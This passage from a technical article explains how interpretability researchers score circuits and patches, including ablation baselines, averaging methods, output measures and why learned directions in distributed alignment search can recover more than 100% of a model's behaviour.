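This is the recovery formula with the signs reversed, because a lower loss is better. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs perfectly scores 100%. A score above 100% would mean that the model predicts text better with the autoencoder's approximation than with its own internal state.

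*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) criticises this floor because setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor approximation scores well. Its researchers put an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 and measured 98.2% of the loss recovered. But the loss with the autoencoder in place was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They prefer this second measure, which doesn't use an ablated floor.

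Both results can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model has a loss of 2.0, the approximation raises it to 2.18, and zero ablation raises it to 12. The loss recovered is 9.82 / 10, or 98.2%. If a milder ablation raised the loss only to 5, the same approximation would score 94%. Neither percentage indicates whether an increase of 0.18 matters, and reducing a large language model's loss by that much can take much more training.

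The shuffled-answer floor in causal scrubbing can also be much worse than guessing, because a confident model has a very high loss when its answer is marked wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers and gives the right one a probability of 97%. Its loss is 0.03, and shuffling the answers raises this to about 1.77. A model that always gave each answer 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so a hypothesis that reduced the model to guessing would still score about 62%.

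Zero ablation is still used despite the criticism. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for its main check on model behaviour, with 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Karvonen and colleagues use zero ablation while other researchers argue for mean ablation, and that scores from the two methods are not comparable. It also lists a measure of how far the approximation shifts the model's output probabilities, which doesn't require an ablation baseline.

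The survey also covers tests of the features themselves, such as sparse probing, which checks whether a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few features. One version, run on 113 datasets, was the most reliable metric in an audit the survey cites, although it can't show whether the model uses the concept. Tests of features can disagree with loss recovered. For example, on models trained on board games, an autoencoder design called Gated scored higher on loss recovered than another design, but the other design captured the state of the board at least as well.

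### Ratio of averages or average of ratios

Researchers also have to combine results from many prompts into one percentage. They can average the outputs and then divide, or calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. The two methods can give very different answers, as in this invented example with two prompts and a floor of zero.

| | Intact model | Circuit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
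| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 300% |
| Ratio of averages | 2.1 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Average of ratios | | | 187.5% |

Dividing the averages weights each prompt by the model's own logit difference, so the first prompt counts 20 times as much as the second. Averaging the percentages weights both prompts equally, even though the model hardly has a preference on the second. The second prompt therefore pushes the average percentage above 100%, although the circuit is off by only 0.4 on it, compared with 1 on the first.

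The average of ratios becomes unstable when the reference and the floor are nearly equal on some prompts. If the floor is zero and the circuit's logit difference is 1, a prompt scores 10,000% when the model's logit difference is 0.01, but −10,000% when it is −0.01. A few such prompts can dominate the average, and adding more prompts may not help, since some of the new ones will also have a reference close to the floor.

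The percentage can also mislead on prompts the model gets wrong. If the model's logit difference is −1 and the circuit's is −2, the recovery is 200%, even though the circuit prefers the wrong answer more strongly. A circuit that got the answer right with a logit difference of 2 would score −200%.

Dividing the averages avoids most of these problems but lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, 86% describes neither prompt well. Hsu and colleagues, who divide averages, say that their circuits "perfectly replicate" the model's behaviour when faithfulness reaches 1, but an average alone can't show this.

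*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* both cite *Sparse Feature Circuits* for their definition of faithfulness, but the first divides one average by another, while the second averages the ratios. Papers don't always make clear that these are different scores.

The garden-path circuits that scored 0.20 and 3.48 come from the second paper. The researchers built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in two models, Pythia-70m and the much larger Gemma-2-2b. They scored each circuit on the logit difference between a continuation that fits the misleading reading and one that rules it out. If the text so far is "After the politician signed the bill", for example, a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, and "was" rules it out.

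| Model | Example sentence | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

The researchers helped each circuit by keeping every feature in the earliest layers when they calculated faithfulness. These features mostly detect particular words, and the feature counts leave them out. The baseline is also milder than ordinary zero ablation, because the researchers set all the features to zero but kept the autoencoder's constant term, which should leave the internal state near its average.

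The researchers think the circuit that scored 3.48 probably left out many important features that push in the opposite direction. Lowering the threshold to include more features moved faithfulness slowly, though not steadily, towards 1, which supports this explanation. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

But the averaging method could also have contributed. The dataset has only 24 sentences of each type, and if 23 of them scored exactly 1 and the last scored 60, the average would be about 3.5. The published figure doesn't show whether the circuit overshot on most sentences or only on a few where the denominator was small. The researchers say they haven't described the full mechanism. However, changing some of the features reversed the model's preferred reading on a larger set of almost 16,000 sentences, which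 is separate evidence that those features matter.

### Retesting the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues were the first to test how much these choices matter. They listed six choices that researchers make when they ablate parts of a model, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

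Their main case was the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed the test:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
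- Ablating the parts outside the circuit without regard to token position lowered the score.
- Using more sentences to calculate the mean for mean ablation raised the score steadily.
- Sentences that introduced the repeated name first scored higher than those that introduced it second.
- Averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores than dividing the averages.

The version that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described ablates connections and accounts for token positions. Its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues call this concerning. They say a score above 100% would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

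Miller and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' simple ratio, which has a fixed floor of zero, so the different ablations changed the score only by changing the circuit's output. Ablating connections removes everything that ablating heads does, plus any connections between the circuit's own heads that aren't on the list. Removing these extra connections raised the score, so they probably lowered the logit difference overall.

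Extra connections can also raise a circuit's score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model has to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They scored each circuit once with only its own connections and once with all the outgoing connections of the components where those connections start. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit described as a list of connections can therefore score much higher or much lower if researchers test it as a list of components.

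Scores for the IOI circuit also varied enormously between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A tiny denominator can produce such a score. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 30,000%. But scores varied among the other prompts too, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They therefore recommend looking at the worst cases as well.

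They found similar problems with a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. Its published test used resample ablation on whole heads. If the researchers who discovered the circuit had ablated connections instead, they might have trusted it less with resample ablation and more with mean ablation.

A strange result came from models whose correct circuits were already known. A tool called Tracr turns a simple program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One such model calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. In this model, one connection from the input to an attention head supplies only the position of each token.

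Whether this connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the type of ablation. Resample ablation replaces the connection's signal with the signal from another input. This changes nothing because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection counts as unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions and breaks the calculation, so the connection is included in the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automated search methods using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but all three methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it. The methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work with connections and compared all three with the resample-ablation circuit instead. All three then recovered that circuit perfectly.

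The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task. On IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to work out that a name comes next and then pick the right one. Mean ablation already provides the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. A circuit that scores 87% on one of these tasks could plausibly score much higher or lower on the other.

### Do the scores hold up on new data?

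Miller and colleagues tested fixed circuits in different ways. More recent studies also change the data used to find the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. When they used a popular fast approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect.

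They then drew 100 random samples from each dataset, allowing repeats, and used each one to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts.

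Circuits were more stable when the prompts were changed more deliberately. With newly generated datasets, the overlap was 0.79 and the circuits' answers differed from the model's on 30% of prompts. With paraphrased prompts, the figures were 0.80 and 15%, but that test covered only two of the three tasks, so its error rate isn't strictly comparable.

Similar scores can also come from very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues tried seven search settings on a small Llama model that had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one given. Six settings produced circuits with error rates of 19% or 20%, although some of these circuits shared less than a tenth of their connections with the most typical one. The seventh setting used a different version of mean ablation, which raised the error rate to 41%.

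Different circuits don't necessarily mean that the model uses different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for their copying task in five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with common tokens generally worked on rare tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

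Larger changes to the prompts can matter more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested circuits on a task in which the model reads a list of objects in boxes and recalls what one box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across four tasks and three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants. A single circuit found on a mixture of addition and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. These scores were at least as high as those of the circuits found on each task alone, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for the whole dataset.

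*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes a stability check that repeats the search on three samples of the data by default and reports the average overlap between the resulting circuits. Three samples can reveal a very unstable circuit, but Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100.

Running a search many times also gives researchers several circuits to choose from. Geng and colleagues found their misrankings among automatically discovered circuits by running each method 30 times on each of 14 tasks, for a total of 1,680 searches. They compared only circuits that the same method had found for the same task. In the misranked pairs, choosing by faithfulness would have discarded a better circuit that the method had already found.

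## Which output measures hide an overshoot, and which allow one?

The recovery formula works with any measure of the model's output, and the same circuit can overshoot on one measure and fall short on another. Most patching studies use the logit difference, which Tanyel and Ayvaz describe as standard. The main alternatives are the probability of the right answer, the logarithm of that probability, accuracy, and KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the intact model's. If P is the intact model's probability for a token and Q is the altered model's, then:

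KL divergence = sum of P × log(P / Q) over all tokens

It is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model's only possible outputs are "Mary" and "John", and "Mary" is always right. On every prompt, the logit difference is 2 in the intact model, 4 in a circuit and 0 with everything ablated. The table gives this circuit's score on all five measures.

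| Measure | Floor | Intact model | Circuit | Recovery | Highest possible recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 200% | No limit |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 127% | 131% |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 119% | 122% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0.33 | 0 | 0.13 | 60% | 100% |

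The circuit doubles the logit difference, but accuracy stays the same because the intact model already prefers "Mary" on every prompt. Probability and log probability show only a small overshoot, since the circuit has nearly reached the top of both scales. KL divergence shows a shortfall of 40%, because it rises whenever the circuit's probabilities differ from the intact model's, even if the difference favours the right answer. A circuit that recovered only 33% of the logit difference (0.66) would have the same KL divergence, 0.13.

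### The room above 100%

Probability and accuracy can't go above 1, so they limit the recovery score:

Highest possible recovery = (1 − floor) / (reference − floor)

With a floor of 0.10 and a reference accuracy of 0.90, the limit is 0.90 / 0.80, or 112.5%. If the reference accuracy is 0.40 instead, the limit is 0.90 / 0.30, or 300%. A score of 112.5% therefore means perfect accuracy in the first case and about 44% accuracy in the second. A large overshoot may mostly reflect a weak reference, and a score may stay near 100% because the reference is already close to perfect accuracy. The same formula gives limits of 734% and 108% for Venhoff and colleagues' small and large pairs of models.

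Readers can work out this limit only if a study reports the scores behind the percentage. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports them for a steering vector that makes a model rely on the text it has been given. The base model relied on the text in 46.7% of the test items, the steered model in 58.4%, and a model trained to do so in 75.9%. Steering recovered 40.0% of the gain from training. A steered model that scored 100% would have recovered 0.533 / 0.292, or about 183%, which is the highest possible recovery.

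The practical limit can be much lower than the theoretical one. Li and Chen (2026), in *Learning to Decide, Not to Reason*, trained a small add-on that steers a language model towards answering directly. Across 13 combinations of model and task, the gains were larger where the base model had more room to improve. On one maths test, the add-on raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 22.4% to 80.9%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the same model went from 80.7% to 80.5%, while the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 50.9% to 61.1%.

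A larger add-on trained with reinforcement learning reached 81.1% on CommonsenseQA with Qwen3.5-4B, 0.4 points above the baseline. The smaller add-on scored 0.2 points below the baseline. If the larger add-on's score were the reference, the smaller one's recovery would be −0.2 / 0.4, or −50%, although both differences are smaller than the spread between training runs. A perfect score would be a recovery of more than 4,800%, but neither method got much past 81%. Near a practical ceiling, the gap between the baseline and the reference can be so small that the recovery percentage is mostly noise.

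Ceilings also make good results harder to tell apart. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulates people of increasing ability taking the same test. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the test became worse at ordering the top fifth, with the rank correlation falling from 0.545 to 0.276. Switching to another scale didn't help, because the information was already missing from the answers. Interpretability researchers can fix this more easily, by rescoring the same runs using the logits behind the correct answers.

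Some researchers deliberately choose a measure that can't exceed 100%. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) studies models that judge whether two texts have the same author. Because small denominators can produce huge percentages, its main measure is how often the patched model still ranks a text by the same author above one by someone else, counting only cases that the clean model ranks correctly. The clean model scores 100% by construction, so the measure can't show an overshoot.

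### Refusals and response lengths after fine-tuning

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used a bounded and a largely unbounded measure in the same study. They built steering permanently into the weights of five models, in one version to stop them refusing harmful requests and in another to make their answers shorter. They then trained the models further, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with a reward model that scores their answers (RLHF), and measured how much of the steering effect remained:

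Preservation = (base model − fine-tuned model) / (base model − steered model)

This is a recovery score with the base model as the floor and the steered model as the reference. Glass and colleagues define values above 1 as overshoot, meaning that fine-tuning has strengthened the steered behaviour. They warn that the refusal-rate and response-length versions of the score are not directly comparable, because refusal rate is bounded and often close to 0 or 1, while response length is effectively unbounded.

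The published averages are enough to work out the limits. Neither the refusal rate nor the length of a response can fall below zero, so length also has a limit in the direction that counts as overshoot here. The table compares these limits with the higher of each model's scores from the two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Model | Refusal: limit | Refusal: highest result | Brevity: limit | Brevity: highest result |
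|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 109% | 100% | 283% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101% | 100% | 200% | 118% |
| Llama-3-8B | 104% | 101% | 242% | 122% |
| Qwen3-14B | 114% | 98% | 225% | 113% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 107% | 89% | 233% | 96% |

Steering had already cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 0.96 to 0.01, so even a model that never refused would score only 0.96 / 0.95, or 101%. The lack of large overshoots for refusal therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuning treats the two behaviours differently. The only overshoot for refusal, 101% for Llama-3-8B, reflects a drop from four refusals to three on 100 prompts.

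The brevity overshoots also differ more in tokens than in percentages. Llama-3-8B's 122% is a drop in average response length from 76.0 to 64.3 tokens, while Qwen3-14B's 113% is a change of only 1.8 tokens. Some of the excess may not come from steering. RLHF shortened the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B's responses by 38.5 tokens and the steered version's by 7.7.

Averaging such scores lets overshoots make up for failures. After supervised fine-tuning, the five brevity scores ranged from −3% to 122% and averaged 73%. If the two overshoots had counted as 100%, the average would have been 65%.

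### What probability misses

Probability cannot fall below zero, and this limit can hide the components that cause overshoots. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 500 IOI sentences by restoring the clean activation of one attention head at a time in a corrupted run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, both the logit difference and KL divergence detected the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. Probability missed L11H10. The correct name from the original sentence had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. A harmful head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as detected, but L11H10 lowered it by 0.022.

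When Zhang and Nanda used three unrelated names instead, the probability of the original correct name fell to 0.0005. They could still detect both negative name movers with the logit difference, but neither with probability. They conclude that probability must fail to detect harmful components whenever the corruption brings the correct answer's probability close to zero, and they generally recommend against using it.

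The upper limit causes a similar problem when researchers leave a harmful head out of a circuit. By the earlier rough estimate, removing L10H7 from GPT-2 small would raise the logit difference from 3.56 to 4.81, a recovery of 135%. If "Mary" and "John" were the only options, those average logit differences would correspond to probabilities of 97.2% and 99.2% for the correct name. Recovery measured in probability, with a floor of 50%, would be 104%, which most readers would probably take for a near-perfect match.

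The choice of measure can also change where a behaviour seems to take place. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which they corrupted by swapping in another landmark. The total effect at the last token of the landmark's name was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token appeared to matter more by probability and the middle tokens by logit difference.

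### Why researchers prefer the logit difference

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the logit difference suits these models. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference. The effect on probability depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 40 percentage points or by 1. Log probability has a similar problem, since it hardly rises once the right answer is the model's top guess.

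Accuracy is even coarser. It changes only when an intervention pushes an answer across a threshold, so one of many contributing components may appear to account for the whole effect and the rest for none of it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding components, but consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a finished explanation, because researchers often care about whether the model answers correctly.

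The logit difference rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong one's goes down, so damage to the model can look like recovery. In the earlier IOI example, a patch that only destroyed the model's preference between the names would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0, a third of the way to the clean run's 4, without supplying any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. Such damage can't produce an overshoot by itself, because losing a preference doesn't create a strong one for the right name.

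The logit difference also leaves out every other token, which can be useful. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. The head helps the model produce a name but not choose between two of them, and its effect cancels out in the difference. But a third token could still have the highest logit, so an overshoot may not involve the model's actual answer.

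*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models compare numbers, scores patches by a normalised logit difference. It also reports how often the patch changes the model's top answer to the intended one. Where that rate is close to zero, the score shows only how far the logits moved. The paper adds that a score of 100% isn't meant to represent a full effect, because the target of the patch isn't an answer to the clean prompt.

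Researchers can compare answers longer than one token in the same way. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values from bar charts, adds up the log probabilities of each answer's tokens and takes the difference between the totals for the right answer and the answer to an altered chart. It doesn't clip the resulting recovery scores to between 0 and 1, so overshoots remain visible. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies the method to a particle-physics classifier, calls overshoots "super-recovery".

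Heimersheim and Nanda mainly advise calculating several measures, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures give different results. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies a model that rates its confidence in its own answers. They scored each patch by the stated confidence, the logit difference and how often the first token of the rating changed.

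Restoring the state just after the answer produced partial recovery on all three measures, and restoring the state just before the rating produced nearly full recovery. The experiment included only ratings that started high, because low ones had little room to fall when the answer was corrupted. But high ratings have little room to rise, so an overshoot would have been much easier to see in the logit difference than in the stated confidence.

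### When an improvement counts as an error

KL divergence can't overshoot, because it is lowest when the circuit's output is identical to the intact model's. This makes it attractive for automated circuit searches, which can otherwise reach a high score by dropping everything that opposes the right answer. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that searching for a high logit difference on IOI could produce circuits that scored over 15. The intact model scored 4.11 on their prompts, so these circuits recovered more than 360% of its score. They call such circuits over-optimised, because a circuit that performs the task better than the model doesn't describe the model accurately.

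They also considered searching for circuits that match the model's logit difference, but found this unstable. Once a circuit exceeds the model's score, the search discards components that it would have kept if the score were too low. The result then depends on the order in which the search tests components.

Minimising KL divergence recovered the connections of the published IOI circuit better than searching for a high logit difference, scoring 0.869 compared with 0.589 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It also found the negative name movers, which the search for a high logit difference never did, but only with a threshold for keeping connections so low that the search also included many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't documented. KL divergence measures every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task.

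Software can return a negative KL divergence, which is mathematically impossible and would produce a false recovery just above 100%. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL formulas in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For simple distributions in standard precision, 86% of results were off by at least 1% when the true value was around 0.0000001, and about three in ten were negative when it was a thousand times smaller. Only 0.1% were off by at least 1% when the true value was between 0.1 and 1. They report that such errors affect 19% to 59% of the scores for individual connections in GPT-2 circuits. A whole circuit's divergence is usually much larger, so it should be less prone to these errors. For example, Conmy and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.44 for the published IOI circuit.

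KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of an error, so the circuits with logit differences of 4 and 0.66 in the opening example look equally wrong. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a directional version, which is the output's divergence from the corrupted run minus its divergence from the clean run. This score rises as the output moves away from the corrupted run and towards the clean one. In that study of steering and refusal, the score gave results similar to the logit difference.

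Subtracting one divergence from the other leaves a constant plus a weighted sum of the logits, where each token's weight is how much more probable it is in the clean run than in the corrupted one. With only two possible answers, this sum is the logit difference multiplied by a constant. If the corrupted run is the ablated model from the opening example, the circuit's directional score is exactly 200%. Directional KL therefore covers the whole vocabulary but, like the logit difference, has no upper limit and allows overshoots.

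## Why can copying a learned part of a state do more than copying all of it?

The overshoots described so far come from choosing which heads or connections to restore. Researchers can also use training to select what to restore. They train a small part of one internal state to carry a concept such as "the subject is plural", then patch only that part. The trained part often changes the output more than the whole state does, as the direction that scored 109.8% did. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated whether this excess comes from the model or from the training.

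### How DAS learns what to copy

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind most of these results. A state in the residual stream is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space instead of to any single number. DAS keeps the model's weights frozen and trains a direction until patching it produces the desired output.

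Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compare DAS with other methods on 29 grammar tasks. One task uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which continues with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which continues with "are". In each pair, the base input corresponds to the corrupted prompt of the earlier examples and the source input to the clean prompt. If d is a direction of length 1, the patch is:

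Patched state = base state + (d · source state − d · base state) × d

The product d · state gives a state's position along d, so the patch gives the base state the source's position along d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a learned set of coordinates. Patching individual neurons is the special case in which the coordinates are the state's original numbers.

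Arora and colleagues compared DAS, which copies a learned part of the state, with whole-state patching, which copies all of it and involves no learning. They scored each patch by how far it moved the logit difference towards the source's answer. On Pythia-6.9b, their largest model, DAS averaged 9.95 and whole-state patching averaged 4.20, even though they call whole-state patching "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested".

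### When the whole state gives exactly 100%

With the base run as the floor and the source run as the reference, whole-state patching must score exactly 100% at what Tanyel and Ayvaz call a complete cut, a set of states through which every path from the input to the output passes. They use two kinds:

- Every token position of one layer, provided that the two sentences have the same length and their positions line up.
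- The readout, which is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Only the conversion to logits follows it.

After a complete cut, the model computes everything from the copied states, which all come from the source run, so its output is exactly the source run's output. This holds for every pair of sentences. If a learned direction scores 120% at a complete cut, it has an effect that copying the source's own state there cannot have.

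Most published experiments patch one position in one layer. This replaces only part of what later layers read, because they also read the other positions. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B pairs of movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

Whole-state patching can also recover more than 100% at a partial cut. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions recovered 120.3% at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, with confidence intervals above 100%. The patched run combines source states at those two positions with base states everywhere else, and this mixture favours the source's answer more than the source run does. Only this model, of the seven tested this way, exceeded 100%. The fair comparison for a learned direction at a partial cut is therefore whole-state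 patching at the same site, whatever its score.

### Why one part can exceed the whole

If the change in the state is small, the output responds to it roughly along a straight line. Let Δ be the change from the base state to the source state, and let w be the gradient, which gives how strongly the logit difference responds to movement in each direction. To a first approximation:

Effect of the whole state = w · Δ

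Effect of direction d = (w · d) × (d · Δ)

When researchers split the state into parts at right angles to each other, the movements of the parts add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is negative. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved this for parts with any number of dimensions and checked the proofs by computer.

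The arithmetic is the same as for the helpful path of 5 and the opposing path of −1, but here the negative part need not correspond to anything in the model that opposes the answer, as the paper's two-dimensional example shows. Suppose that switching the input changes the state by (1, 0) and that the gradient is (1, 1).

| What the patch copies | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
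| The direction of the change | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the change and the gradient | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Everything at right angles to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Switching the input doesn't change the second number. The halfway direction raises it by 0.354, which also affects the output, and the remaining part lowers it by the same amount. The remaining part's effect of −0.207 is negative only because it undoes this increase, whereas L10H7 is a head that pushes the output towards the wrong name. The halfway direction has the largest effect, but it describes what the input changed less accurately than the direction (1, 0), which scores exactly 100%.

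How large the excess can be depends on the angle θ between the change and the gradient. A direction that lies between them, at an angle φ from the change, has an effect proportional to cos φ × cos(θ − φ), while the whole state's effect is proportional to cos θ. The product is largest halfway, at φ = θ/2, which gives:

Largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½ × (1 + 1 / cos θ)

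The ratio is 100% at 0°, 121% at 45°, 150% at 60° and 338% at 80°. It has no upper limit, because close to 90° copying the whole state has almost no effect while copying the best direction still has one. At exactly 90°, copying a direction can change an output that copying the whole state does not change, possibly through a pathway that is normally inactive.

This formula assumes that the gradient points the same way for every pair of sentences. The general version combines all the pairs in a matrix:

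M = average of ½ × (wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

The average effect of a single direction can take any value from the smallest eigenvalue of M to the largest, and the eigenvalues add up to the effect of the whole state. In the example above, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207.

The largest eigenvalue can also be smaller than the sum. Suppose one pair changes the state only along the first axis, another changes it only along the second, and the output responds to each change. No single direction can copy both changes fully, and the best average effect is half that of copying the whole state. Copying a learned direction is therefore not guaranteed to do more than copying the whole state. The model and the sentences determine the range of possible effects, and the training method determines where in that range the learned direction falls.

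### What the training rewards

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the source's answer, which reaches zero only when that probability is 100%. If the source run gives "are" a probability of 90%, copying the whole readout reproduces that 90%, for a loss of 0.105. Copying only a direction that raises the probability to 99% gives a loss of 0.010, so training selects for that direction even though the result no longer matches the source run. The circuit searches that recovered more than 360% also scored higher for exceeding the original behaviour, because they maximised the logit difference.

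Other methods of finding a direction lack this incentive. One is to train the direction to minimise the squared difference between its effect and the total effect, which penalises overshoots and shortfalls alike. Another is to ignore the output and use a difference of means, such as the average state over sentences with plural subjects minus the average over sentences with singular ones. If the theory is right, directions trained with cross-entropy should have effects near the top of the available range, and directions found by the other two methods should have effects near 100%.

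### Fourteen models at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks include all 29 from CausalGym and 15 grammatical constructions from Kumon and Yanaka's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). The others cover movie reviews, IOI, and facts about cities, people and objects from the RAVEL benchmark. They counted each task in each model as a case and kept the 1,168 cases that had enough test pairs and a clearly positive total effect.

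They trained directions at the readout, where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. For every loss, they used the same three random starting directions and the same training pairs. They also searched for the direction with the largest effect, and in 1,124 cases they found one that scored significantly above 100%. Cross-entropy DAS scored above 100% in 1,096 of those cases. The table gives the results for most of the sources.

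| Tasks | Cases | Cross-entropy: median recovery | Squared error: median distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | 404 | 279% | 2.4% |
| Kumon and Yanaka | 210 | 161% | 4.0% |
| Movie-review templates and similar | 118 | 335% | 8.4% |
| RAVEL | 270 | 235% | 3.7% |
| IOI with two names | 13 | 180% | 0.5% |
| IOI with twenty names | 13 | 16% | 83.1% |

Over all 1,168 cases, training with cross-entropy gave a median recovery of 234%, while training with squared error gave effects that differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. Only the loss was changed, so it must account for the difference. A third loss, which trains the patched model to match all of the source run's output probabilities, gave median recoveries of 91% to 106%, depending on the model.

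In IOI with twenty names, each pair of names has its own gradient, so no single direction can work for every pair. When Tanyel and Ayvaz let DAS train 16 dimensions instead of one on this task, it recovered 113% to 160% of the behaviour. Extra dimensions made little difference on most other tasks. A learned part that stays below 100% may therefore have too few dimensions to exceed 100%.

The excess is so large because of the angle between the average change in the state and the gradient. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 330%. Most of what changes between the two sentences doesn't affect the choice between those answers. A patch along the halfway direction is only 77% as long as the whole change, but it moves the state 3.3 times as far along the gradient. The angle, calculated before any training, predicted the largest possible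 effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which limits its logits.

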